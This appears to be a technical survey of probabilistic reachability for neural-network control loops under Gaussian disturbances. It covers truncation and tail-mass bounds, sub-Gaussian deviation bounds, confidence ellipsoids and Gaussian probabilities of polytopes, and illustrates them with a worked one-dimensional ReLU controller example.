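# Probabilistic reachability of neural network control systems under stochastic disturbances

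## Neural controllers under random disturbance: the system, the question and the kinds of answer

A neural control loop is a dynamical system in which a trained neural network computes the control input at each time step from the system's state or an observation of it. In a small drone, for example, the state is position and velocity. The network turns the state into motor commands, and the motors and the air, including random gusts, produce the next state, which is fed back to the network. Probabilistic reachability, a field between control theory and formal verification, studies how likely such a system is to enter a given set of states within a given time. If the set is one to avoid, such as the states where the drone hits a wall or stalls, the probability of entering it is the *failure probability*, and the goal is to prove an upper bound on it.

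Control theorists have computed reachable sets for decades, but their traditional methods do not account for a neural network in the control loop, as Everett, Habibi and colleagues point out in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021). Newer methods do. Most work on safe control assumes that the disturbance stays within known limits, but such limits are uncommon in practice, according to *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025). Unbounded disturbances arise when a robot estimates its position by Kalman filtering or by simultaneous localization and mapping, two standard ways of inferring a state from noisy sensors.

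### The system and a small example

The model throughout is

$$x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + w(t).$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state, a list of $n$ numbers. The *closed-loop map* $f$ gives the next state before noise is added. If the physics sends state $x$ and input $u$ to $g(x,u)$, and the network $\pi$ sets the input, then $f(x) = g(x, \pi(x))$. The *process noise* $w(t)$ is a Gaussian vector with mean zero, drawn independently at each step. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps over which the system must stay safe.

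A one-dimensional loop is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Its controller is a network with two hidden neurons,

$$u(x) = 0.5 - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z)$ is a very common activation function. The next state is $x + u(x) + w$, and $w$ has standard deviation 0.5. The system starts at 0 and fails when $|x| \ge 2$.

For $x$ between −1 and 1, the first neuron is on and the second is off, so $u(x) = 0.5 - 0.5(x+1) = -0.5x$ and the loop halves the state, giving $f(x) = 0.5x$. Above 1, both neurons are on and their slopes cancel, so $u(x) = -0.5$ and $f(x) = x - 0.5$. Below −1, both are off and $f(x) = x + 0.5$. The controller's correction therefore grows with distance from the target until $|x| = 1$, then stays at 0.5. From $x = 1.9$ it can only bring the state back to 1.4, and a push of 1.2 standard deviations then carries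 the state out.

### Where the randomness enters

Randomness can occur in the initial state, at each step or in the observation, and a method built for one of these cases may not work for the others.

If only the initial state is random, the state at time $t$ is a fixed function of $x(0)$, and a good controller shrinks the uncertainty. In the example, an initial error of 0.8 becomes 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. Process noise adds new uncertainty at every step. If the halving held everywhere, the variance of the state would converge to $0.25/(1-0.25) = 1/3$ rather than to zero.

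Noise in the observation passes through the network before it reaches the state. Suppose the controller receives $x + v$ in place of $x$. Near the target, the next state is then $x - 0.5(x+v) = 0.5x - 0.5v$, so half the sensor error reaches the state, while none does where the network saturates. The effect of a Gaussian sensor error on the next state therefore depends on the current state and is no longer Gaussian. The model of Everett and colleagues includes both process and measurement noise, but with known, finite ranges and unknown distributions.

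Some work assumes no distribution over initial states. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, require a bound that holds from every state in an initial set. Such a bound also holds for any distribution over that set, so a safety proof loses no generality, though the bound may be looser than one derived for a particular distribution.

### What deterministic verification computes

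If the noise is bounded, ordinary reachability analysis applies. It starts with a set that contains the initial state, repeatedly computes a set certain to contain the next state, and checks that none of these sets intersects the unsafe set. The computed sets may include states the system cannot reach. The network is the difficult part, and the usual tool for it is *bound propagation*, which computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a network's output over a region of inputs.

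Take the example's controller over $0.5 \le x \le 1.5$. The crudest version pushes intervals through the layers. The first neuron's output lies in $[1.5, 2.5]$. The second neuron's input lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, so its output lies in $[0, 0.5]$. Putting the worst cases together,

$$u \in [\,0.5 - 1.25 + 0,\; 0.5 - 0.75 + 0.25\,] = [-0.75,\, 0],$$

and adding $x \in [0.5, 1.5]$ puts the next state (before noise) in $[-0.25, 1.5]$. The true range is $[0.25, 1]$.

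The slack arises because interval arithmetic treats the several occurrences of $x$ as unrelated. Linear bounds keep the connection. Over this region the first neuron is always on, so its output is exactly $x+1$. The second neuron's output is at least 0 and at most $0.5x - 0.25$, the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. Substituting both into the controller gives

$$-0.5x \;\le\; u(x) \;\le\; -0.25x - 0.125,$$

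and so $0.5x \le x + u(x) \le 0.75x - 0.125$. Over the region that is $[0.25, 1]$, which happens to be exact.

Larger networks require repeating the same two steps many times. CROWN, a widely used algorithm of this kind, encloses each nonlinear function between two linear ones that are valid on that function's input range, then carries the linear bounds backwards from the output to the input (*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, 2025). Interval propagation is the special case with all slopes set to zero (*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, 2023). In either version, a smaller input region gives tighter bounds, so verification tools often cut the initial set into pieces. Everett and colleagues also explain that it is a mistake to bound the control first and then add its extremes to every state, because no single state would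 receive both extremes. The gap between $[-0.25, 1.5]$ and $[0.25, 1]$ is a small example of this.

This works only partly for loops without random noise. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on twelve benchmark loops, whose controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, CORA finished in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour, and JuliaReach succeeded only from an initial set a hundred times narrower in each uncertain direction. A spacecraft docking problem remained unsolved for another year. Its simulated trajectories look stable, but CORA's computed set blows up. The lists of solved and unsolved instances had hardly changed since 2025.

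Networks are easier to analyse on their own than in a closed loop. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe a separate contest for them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and tools can analyse some isolated networks that are larger than any in the closed-loop set.

The only disturbance in the twelve control loops is an error of at most 0.0001 in a unicycle's acceleration. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) list several closed-loop verifiers that cannot account for probabilistic behaviour, and say that research on the probabilistic case is scarce.

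### Why Gaussian noise defeats it

A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so after one step from $x(0) = 0$ the example's state can be any real number, and the smallest set that contains every possible state is the whole line. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024) show this in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* with the even simpler system $x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t)$. The whole line always meets the unsafe set, so the result is the same for an excellent controller and a useless one. A useful answer has to involve probability. One option is to compute a set that contains the state at time $t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, as Liu and colleagues do. Another is to truncate the noise and account for the probability that was cut off.

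The horizon must also be finite. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, observe that with additive Gaussian noise the probability of staying safe forever is zero. In the example, the system is safest at position 0, but even there the next push has probability 0.000063 of exceeding four standard deviations and making the system unsafe. The risk is greater from every other safe state, so the probability of staying safe for $T$ steps is at most $(1 - 0.000063)^T$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows.

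### Why the distribution is out of reach

An obvious plan is to compute the distribution of the state at each time and read off the mass in the unsafe set. The density $p_t$ of $x(t)$ obeys the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation,

$$p_{t}(y) = \int p(y \mid x)\, p_{t-1}(x)\, dx,$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the density of the next state given the present one. For this system $p(y \mid x)$ is a Gaussian centred on $f(x)$, as simple as one could wish. Yet, as Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues note in *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (2024), the integral is intractable in general and $p_t$ is not Gaussian once $f$ is nonlinear.

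In the example, the state $x(1)$ is exactly Gaussian, and the difficulty starts at time 2. To get $p_2$, one has to split the integral at −1 and 1, where the formula for $f$ changes. Each of the three pieces is a Gaussian multiplied by values of the normal distribution function, so $p_2$ can still be written down. But every further step triples the number of pieces and adds a dimension to the integrals. Even with only two neurons, the density at time 10 is a sum of $3^9 = 19{,}683$ terms, each a nine-dimensional Gaussian integral over a region with flat sides.

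The probability of being unsafe at time 2 is about 0.00055. Replacing $f$ by its linear approximation at 0, which is $0.5x$, makes every $p_t$ Gaussian but gives a probability of 0.00035, more than a third too low. The approximation overstates the controller's strength where the network saturates, which is the region from which failures come, and the error cannot be seen from the calculation itself.

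### The exact failure probability

The failure probability does have an exact definition that bypasses $p_t$. It runs backwards in time. Write $V_k(x)$ for the probability that a system in state $x$ at time $k$ is in the unsafe set at some time from $k$ to $T$. At the end of the horizon, $V_T(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Before that,

$$V_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is unsafe},\\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,V_{k+1}(f(x)+w)\,] & \text{if } x \text{ is safe}, \end{cases}$$

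and $V_0(x(0))$ is the failure probability. In 2008 Abate, Prandini and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, proved this for a wider class of systems, in which the state may also jump between discrete modes. The proof starts from the observation that "unsafe at some time" is the maximum over time of a quantity that is 1 in the unsafe set and 0 outside it. Because the next state depends on the past only through the present one, the expected maximum unfolds into one expectation per step. The constant 1 on the unsafe set matters: a path that has once failed counts as failed, wherever it goes afterwards.

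With one step left, the example has $V_{T-1}(0) = 0.000063$, $V_{T-1}(1) = 0.00135$ and $V_{T-1}(1.5) = 0.023$, and the value reaches 0.16 just inside the boundary. Almost all the risk is in a thin layer near the boundary that the state seldom visits. Continuing the recursion by numerical integration gives a failure probability from $x(0)=0$ of about 0.0006 for $T=2$, 0.0041 for $T=5$ and 0.0107 for $T=10$.

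This is easy in one dimension, but exact computation is generally infeasible because the recursion needs an expectation at each of uncountably many states, and the size of a grid fine enough to approximate them grows exponentially with the dimension. The recursion is still useful because it has a property that Chen and colleagues call monotonicity. If a function lies above $V_{k+1}$ everywhere, then applying one backward step to it yields a function that lies above $V_k$ everywhere. We can therefore replace the true $V$ with any larger function that is easier to handle and still get an upper bound on the failure probability. Laurenti and Lahijanian show that barrier functions and finite abstractions, two families of methods usually considered quite different, both do this.

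### At one time, or at any time

A *marginal* bound limits the probability of being unsafe at one given step. The failure probability concerns the whole horizon, and confusing the two is an easy way to overstate a result. With $U$ for the unsafe set, they are related by

$$\max_{t \le T} P(x(t) \in U) \;\le\; P(\text{failure within } T) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} P(x(t) \in U).$$

For the example with $T = 2$, the marginal probabilities of being outside are 0 at the start, 0.000063 at time 1 and 0.000552 at time 2. Their sum is 0.000616, slightly more than the failure probability of 0.000602, because it counts paths that are outside at both times twice. The more important gap is between the failure probability and the marginal probability at time 2. This gap is about 0.000049 and comes from paths that leave at time 1 but are back inside at time 2 because the controller pulls them back. They make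 up more than three quarters of the paths that leave at time 1. If crossing the boundary means hitting a wall, these paths have crashed, but the distribution at time 2 does not show it.

The sets of Liu and colleagues and the approximate distributions of Figueiredo and colleagues each describe one time step at a time. Extending either to the whole horizon takes a further argument, and the sum above is the simplest one. It adds little conservatism at $T=2$, but this may not hold over long horizons.

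### What a stated number can mean

Even once it is clear which probability is meant, "the failure probability is at most 0.02" can rest on very different foundations.

The answer may be a *sound* bound, meaning one that is proved for the stated model. Figueiredo and colleagues prove such bounds on the largest error in the probability of any event at a given time. Vinzent and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, for networks that steer systems with integer-valued states and finitely many random outcomes per action (so no Gaussian noise). If the real gusts have a standard deviation of 0.6 but the model uses 0.5, the bound still holds for the model but is no longer guaranteed for the real system.

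The number may instead hold with a stated *confidence*. One runs or simulates the system many times and derives a bound that is correct unless the sample was unrepresentative, which has a small probability. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) train a controller to steer through sets of states from which safe arrival is guaranteed. They then check it by conformal prediction, which calibrates a bound on sampled runs so that a fresh run respects it with a chosen probability. They fairly describe this as formal verification that yields statistical safety guarantees, but "formal verification" alone would suggest a result of the first sort. Sampling gives a weaker guarantee than that, but it can be used with networks of any size and can work without a formula for $f$.

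The remaining kind of answer is a *numerical estimate*, such as the linear approximation above, with no statement about its error. Figueiredo and colleagues place most of the older literature on propagating uncertainty here, including Taylor expansions, numerical integration and the propagation of sample points, because these methods come without error bounds. The figure of 0.0107 for the example at $T=10$ is also an estimate rather than a bound, but it was computed on a grid fine enough that bounds on that system can be compared against it. Estimates can also be the right tool for finding failures. CORA simulates random runs first, and if one violates the specification, it repeats that run with guaranteed enclosures because, as Sasaki and colleagues write, "simulations are not sound".

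Comparisons between tools for stochastic systems are still at an early stage. The stochastic category of the same competition series introduced three recent tools and a set of simplified benchmarks, because earlier tools had not been directly comparable (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025).

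## Bounded sets from unbounded noise: truncation, tail mass and deviation bounds

Worst-case reachability needs bounded noise, but Gaussian noise is unbounded. The simplest fix is to choose a bounded set $B$, such as all noise values within three standard deviations of the mean, and assume for now that every noise term falls in $B$. A worst-case tool, such as the one by Everett and colleagues, can then compute sets certain to contain the state. If none of these sets meets the unsafe set, the system can fail only when some noise term falls outside $B$, and the probability of that is easy to calculate.

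### The price of the tail

Let $p$ be the probability that a single noise term falls outside $B$. This is the *tail mass* of one step. The $T$ terms are independent, so all of them fall inside with probability $(1-p)^T$, and

$$P(\text{failure within } T) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^T \;\le\; Tp.$$

The last step uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. It holds even for dependent noise. For ten steps and a cut at three standard deviations, the two expressions give 0.0267 and 0.0270, so the simpler one is only slightly looser. Both cover the whole horizon, because the condition that every push was in $B$ applies to the whole path.

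In $n$ dimensions, a box truncates $nT$ noise values instead of $T$. To keep the total tail at 1% over ten steps, the noise must be truncated at 3.29 standard deviations in a one-dimensional system and at 3.93 in a system with twelve independent noise coordinates. The corners of the twelve-dimensional box lie 13.6 standard deviations from its centre, and a worst-case tool has to allow for a disturbance at any of them. A ball with the same tail mass has a radius of 5.74 standard deviations, but it extends further along each axis than the box does, so the better shape depends on which directions the loop amplifies.

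The tail masses $p_0, \dots, p_{T-1}$ need not be equal, because the failure probability is at most $\delta$ whenever they add up to at most $\delta$. Wide truncation sets make sense at steps where the controller will later damp the noise, and narrow ones elsewhere.

### Ten steps of the example

In the running example $f$ is increasing, so the worst case is the largest possible push in the same direction at every step. If the noise is truncated at 1.25 standard deviations, or 0.625, the largest possible state is 0.625 at time 1, 0.94 at time 2 and 1.09 at time 3. From then on the controller's correction is saturated at 0.5, so this maximum grows by 0.125 per step and reaches 1.97 at time 10. This is just safe, and the widest truncation that remains safe is 1.257 standard deviations.

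A push stays within 1.25 standard deviations with probability 0.789. The bound on the failure probability is therefore $1 - 0.789^{10}$, or about 0.91, while the true value is about 0.0107. The simpler bound $Tp$ is 2.1, which is useless because it exceeds 1.

Widening the cut doesn't help. At three standard deviations, the probability that any of the ten pushes exceeds the cut is only 0.027, but the largest possible state is 1.5 at time 1 and 2.5 at time 2, so the worst-case proof fails. Dividing the risk unevenly among the pushes hardly helps either. The best division cuts the first push, which the controller has the most time to damp, at 1.63 standard deviations and the other nine at 1.24, which gives a bound of 0.90.

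The problem is that the calculation uses the Gaussian distribution only to find the probability mass outside the truncation interval. Inside the interval, it allows any sequence of disturbances, however unlikely. Coming near 1.97 takes ten successive disturbances close to the same end of the interval. The probability that ten successive disturbances all lie between 1 and 1.25 standard deviations above the mean is about $2 \times 10^{-13}$, but the proof must still exclude this path, which it can do only by keeping the interval narrow.

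The tail itself therefore need not add much to the bound. Truncating at four standard deviations leaves a tail mass of 0.0006 over ten steps, and a method that tracked the probabilities within that range could in principle prove a bound of about 0.011. Tail mass can still dominate the bound when the rest of the calculation is precise, as in some results on the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

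### Rescaling changes the model

The Gaussian density restricted to $B$ has total mass $1-p$. A method that tracks probabilities inside $B$ can either use this density as it is or divide it by $1-p$ to get a probability distribution, the *truncated Gaussian*. The choice affects which system the result is about.

Suppose we leave the density alone, and let $q$ be the probability that the system fails while every push stays inside $B$. The original system then fails with probability at most

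$$q + 1-(1-p)^T.$$

This is sound, because it counts every path with a push outside the cut as a failure.

Dividing by $1-p$ at each step gives a different system, one in which large pushes never happen. Its failure probability is $\tilde q = q/(1-p)^T$. In the example with a cut at 1.25 standard deviations, $\tilde q$ is exactly zero at $T=10$, while the original system fails about once in a hundred runs. To say anything about the original, one has to undo the rescaling and add the tail,

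$$P(\text{failure within } T) \;\le\; (1-p)^T\,\tilde q + 1-(1-p)^T,$$

which gives the same number as before.

*Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) states its safety theorem for a Gaussian disturbance truncated at $\gamma$ standard deviations. The theorem holds for the truncated disturbance, but anyone who models the real disturbance as Gaussian must add the tail probability to the bound on the probability of failure. The same applies to papers on neural certificates that assume noise of bounded support.

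Truncation can also be harmless. In a market model, Liu and colleagues cap the noise at 5% of the current price or quantity. At the starting values, this cap exceeds fifty standard deviations, so the capped and uncapped models are practically identical.

### Bounding the deviation instead

A better approach treats the disturbances as random and bounds their accumulated effect. Let $X_t$ be the state of the system with noise and $x_t$ the state without it, both starting from the same initial state. If the distance between them is at most $r$ with probability $1-\delta$, then a set that contains every noise-free trajectory, enlarged by $r$ in all directions, contains $X_t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The reachability tool then only has to analyze the noise-free system.

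This idea is old for linear systems. Hewing and Zeilinger (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems using Probabilistic Reachable Sets*, split the state into a nominal part and an error in this way, and the error is Gaussian when the noise is Gaussian. The difficulty for nonlinear systems is finding a radius small enough to be useful. Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*, found one in continuous time, and Liu and colleagues extended it to discrete time.

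The result covers more than Gaussian noise. A random vector $w$ with mean zero is *sub-Gaussian* with variance proxy $\sigma^2$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\, e^{\lambda \langle \ell, w\rangle} \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2} \quad \text{for every number } \lambda \text{ and every unit vector } \ell.$$

In words, its tails in every direction are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. Any bounded noise with mean zero qualifies.

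The other ingredient is a Lipschitz constant $L$ of the closed-loop map, a number with $\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\|x-y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. It limits how fast the loop can pull two trajectories apart. The accumulated variance is at most

$$\Psi_t = \sigma^2\,(1 + L^2 + L^4 + \dots + L^{2(t-1)}),$$

and at each time $t$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|X_t - x_t\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\Psi_t\,\big(\varepsilon_1 n + \varepsilon_2 \log(1/\delta)\big)},$$

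where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are constants. For $L<1$ the loop is *contracting*: it forgets old noise, and $\Psi_t$ never exceeds $\sigma^2/(1-L^2)$. At $L=1$ the radius grows like $\sqrt t$, and for $L>1$ it grows exponentially. The continuous-time version has a contraction rate $c$ in place of $L$, with distances changing at most like $e^{ct}$.

The proof follows the difference $v_t = X_t - x_t$, which obeys

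$$v_{t+1} = \big[f(X_t) - f(x_t)\big] + w(t).$$

The bracket has length at most $L\|v_t\|$. The usual next step would be to bound $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\langle \ell, v_t\rangle}$ for each direction $\ell$, but this fails because a nonlinear $f$ moves the mean of $X_t$ away from $x_t$. Jafarpour and colleagues instead average $e^{\lambda\langle \ell, v\rangle}$ over all unit vectors $\ell$. The average depends only on the length of $v$ and increases with it, so replacing the bracket by $Lv_t$ can only make it larger. Adding the noise multiplies its expectation by at most $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$. After $t$ steps the expectation is at most $e^{\lambda^2\Psi_t/2}$, just as for a Gaussian with variance $\Psi_t$, and the tail bound follows. In one dimension the average is $\cosh(\lambda v)$ and the result is simply

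$$P(|X_t - x_t| \ge r) \le 2e^{-r^2/(2\Psi_t)}.$$

An older argument bounds the mean square of the deviation and applies Markov's inequality, which gives a radius proportional to $\sqrt{1/\delta}$. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$ that factor is 1,000, whereas $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ is 3.7. The gain over truncation comes instead from independent disturbances partly cancelling. If $L=1$, they typically move the state by about $\sigma\sqrt t$, while an adversary restricted to disturbances of size $b$ can move it by $bt$.

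Liu and colleagues show that the dependence on $n$ and $\delta$ cannot be improved without further assumptions, but later work improved the constants to $\varepsilon_1 = \log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon^2}\big/\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 2/\varepsilon^2$. In twelve dimensions with $\delta = 0.001$, the radius in units of $\sqrt{\Psi_t}$ is about 10.4 with the original constants and about 6.4 with the newer ones if $\varepsilon$ is chosen well. The exact value for a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction is 5.7.

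### From one time to the whole path

The radius above gives a marginal bound, which holds at each time separately. In their last experiment, Jafarpour and colleagues conclude that a simulated vehicle avoids all obstacles throughout five seconds with probability at least 99.9%, but their theorem guarantees that probability only at each instant.

For discrete time, Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, use the union bound to extend the deviation bound from a single step to all $T$ steps at once. They allow each step a risk of $\delta/T$, which replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ with $\log(T/\delta)$ in the radius. They then shrink the safe set by this radius and check that the noise-free system stays inside the smaller set.

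Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, largely avoid the union bound by applying a martingale inequality to the averaged exponential. At $L=1$, the radius that holds at time $T$ alone then holds for the entire path with the same probability. For contracting systems this argument is too conservative over long horizons, so they split the horizon into windows and add up the risks. In discrete time, single-step windows, which amount to the union bound, are often close to optimal.

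In the running example the noise-free state stays at 0, so the deviation is the state itself. The slope of $f$ is 1 wherever the network saturates, so $L=1$ and $\Psi_{10} = 2.5$. The bound for the whole path is $2e^{-4/5}$, or 0.90. This is no better than truncation, because the worst-case calculation there used the true $f$, including the halving near the target, which $L=1$ does not account for. If truncation also used only $L=1$, it would need a cut at 0.4 standard deviations and give a bound of 0.99999.

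Setting $L = 0.75$ recovers part of the loss. This value is enough because the proof only compares $X_t$ with $x_t = 0$, and $|f(x)| \le 0.75|x|$ for every safe $x$. The values of $f$ beyond 2 don't matter, since a path that gets there has already failed. The bounds for the ten steps then add up to 0.42.

| Horizon | Widest safe cut (standard deviations) | Truncation bound | Deviation bound, $L=0.75$ | Failure probability (numerical) |
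|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.00006 | 0.0007 | 0.00006 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.0041 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.0107 |

As the horizon grows, the widest safe cut shrinks towards one standard deviation and the truncation bound approaches 1 geometrically. The deviation bound grows by about 0.06 per step and becomes vacuous at $T=20$. Most of its remaining slack comes from using a factor of 0.75 everywhere, although the state is usually where the factor is 0.5. If the controller halved the state everywhere, the deviation bound at $T=10$ would be 0.043 and the truncation bound 0.37.

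### The experiments, and where the network comes in

None of the four papers by Jafarpour, Liu and Chen tests a neural controller. Their examples are linear systems, a pendulum with linear feedback, the market model, a fixed-wing aircraft, wheeled vehicles with hand-designed feedback, and a chain of three masses under model predictive control, which picks each input by solving an optimisation problem.

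Within that range the results are good. For the aircraft, Liu and colleagues computed sets for 200 time steps at $\delta = 10^{-4}$, and all 2,000 simulated flights stayed inside them. In the masses experiment, the older radius based on Markov's inequality left the controller without any admissible input for $\delta$ below 0.04. With the radius from the 2025 paper the controller worked at $\delta = 0.002$, and none of 3,000 simulated runs broke a constraint. (That paper reports using $\varepsilon = 1/16$, which suits the original constants. In the newer formula it would make the radius for the three-dimensional vehicle about twelve times larger than necessary, so it is probably a leftover.)

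The theorem allows the closed loop to include a neural network, but it requires a proven upper bound on $L$ for the whole closed-loop map. I expect this requirement to cause trouble in practice, because a network's guaranteed Lipschitz constant can be far above its typical slope, and any excess over 1 compounds at every step. For the aircraft, the constants came from local estimates based on simulation, so the resulting bound is only as reliable as those estimates.

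The right constant depends on how the noise-free trajectory is generated. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) correctly uses the constant of the system without its controller, because its noise-free copy receives the same inputs as the noisy system. Those inputs respond to the noise, so the copy's path is also random. Verifying a fixed network against a noise-free trajectory computed in advance requires the constant of the closed loop.

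Work in 2026 has mostly extended the theory. *Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) allows both the contraction rate and the distance metric to change over time, which suits a controller that is strong in some phases of a manoeuvre and weak in others. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a whole-path radius to plan motions that must meet timed requirements.

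### Confidence ellipsoids and probabilistic zonotopes

For a linear loop $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + w(t)$ one can skip the Lipschitz constant and track the covariance itself, which obeys $\Sigma_{t+1} = A\Sigma_t A^\top + W$, where $W$ is the covariance of the noise. The set

$$\{x : (x-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (x-\mu_t) \le k\},$$

with $\mu_t$ the mean, is a *confidence ellipsoid*. If the state is Gaussian, the right $k$ for probability $1-\delta$ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution. If only the mean and covariance are available, Chebyshev's inequality gives $k = n/\delta$. In two dimensions at 99.9%, that is the difference between 3.7 and 45 standard deviations. Moussa, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise*, look for a middle way when $A$ is itself uncertain. They bound exponential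 moments as well as the covariance, and their sets can be smaller than those from the covariance alone.

*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) applies the ellipsoid to a network with random input. The method encloses the network's outputs for all inputs in an ellipsoid of probability $1-\delta$. If every output in the enclosure is safe, the network is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. The method truncates only once, at the input, and again ignores how probability is distributed inside the ellipsoid.

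*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) replaces the probability of a violation with its average severity in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, maximized over all distributions with the given mean and covariance. The experiments include a linear system with two state variables and a neural network controller in closed loop. However, only the current state is random and the analysis covers one step, so it doesn't address how process noise accumulates.

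A *probabilistic zonotope* combines bounded and Gaussian uncertainty in one object. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments, and the probabilistic version adds a Gaussian vector:

$$c + \sum_i \beta_i g_i + \sum_j \xi_j h_j, \qquad |\beta_i| \le 1, \quad \xi_j \sim N(0,1).$$

A probabilistic zonotope remains one, with no approximation, after a linear map or the addition of Gaussian noise. The user therefore truncates the Gaussian part only when checking a time step for safety, and independent disturbances can cancel before then. The user cannot delay truncation this way with a ReLU, because its output is not Gaussian and the error of any linear approximation to it is unbounded over the real line. Bounding the error requires truncating the Gaussian before it enters the network, so the probability bound must account for the discarded tail at every step.

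## Computing the Gaussian probability of a polytope

A method that tracks probability inside the truncated region has to integrate a Gaussian density over sets. For ReLU networks, these sets are usually *polytopes*, regions defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Probabilistic star sets can produce tens of thousands of polytopes for a single network. The integral has a formula for a few special shapes, and the rest require an estimate or a bound.

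### Boxes, and why most polytopes are not boxes

In one dimension the problem is solved. Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien (2011), in *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation*, note that standard software computes the normal distribution function $\Phi$ to machine precision, and that nothing comparable exists in several dimensions. A box with independent coordinates reduces to the one-dimensional case, because its probability is a product:

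$$P(a_i \le z_i \le b_i \text{ for all } i) = \prod_i \frac12\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{b_i-\mu_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_i}\Big) - \operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_i}\Big)\right].$$

Gaussian-mixture methods use such box masses as weights, and Markov-chain abstractions use them as transition probabilities.

The obstacle is the angles between the polytope's faces, not correlation. If $z$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma = LL^\top$, then $z = \mu + L\xi$ with $\xi$ a standard Gaussian, and the polytope $Az \le b$ becomes $AL\xi \le b - A\mu$, which is a polytope in independent coordinates. A standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so the product formula covers every region whose faces are parallel or perpendicular to each other in the $\xi$ coordinates. A general polytope has faces at other angles, and no rotation can make them all parallel or perpendicular.

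Rotating the triangle $x \ge 0$, $y \ge 0$, $x+y \le 1$ by 45 degrees aligns its long side with an axis but tilts the other two. Its probability under the standard two-dimensional Gaussian still has an exact value, because four copies of the triangle around the origin form a tilted square, which can be rotated into an axis-aligned box. The square has probability $\operatorname{erf}(1/2)^2 = 0.2709$, and the triangle has a quarter of that, 0.0677. Polytopes from a network have no such symmetry, but the known value makes the triangle a good test case.

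### Genz's method

The usual estimator, which Alan Genz published in 1992, draws the coordinates one at a time. For the triangle, $x$ must lie between 0 and 1, which has probability 0.3413. The estimator draws $x$ from the Gaussian restricted to that interval. Then $y$ must lie between 0 and $1-x$, which has probability $\Phi(1-x) - 0.5$. The product of the two probabilities is one sample, and its expected value is the triangle's mass.

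In general, a change of coordinates first puts the inequalities into the form $l \le Lx \le u$ with $L$ lower triangular, so that the $k$-th inequality involves only the first $k$ coordinates. Given $x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}$, the limits on $x_k$ are

$$\tilde l_k = \frac{l_k - \sum_{j<k} L_{kj}x_j}{L_{kk}}, \qquad \tilde u_k = \frac{u_k - \sum_{j<k} L_{kj}x_j}{L_{kk}}.$$

For each coordinate $k$ in turn, the method computes $p_k = \Phi(\tilde u_k) - \Phi(\tilde l_k)$, draws a number $U_k$ between 0 and 1, and sets $x_k = \Phi^{-1}(\Phi(\tilde l_k) + U_k p_k)$. The value of the sample is the product of all the $p_k$. The last coordinate needs no draw, so the $d$-dimensional integral becomes an average over a $(d-1)$-dimensional unit cube.

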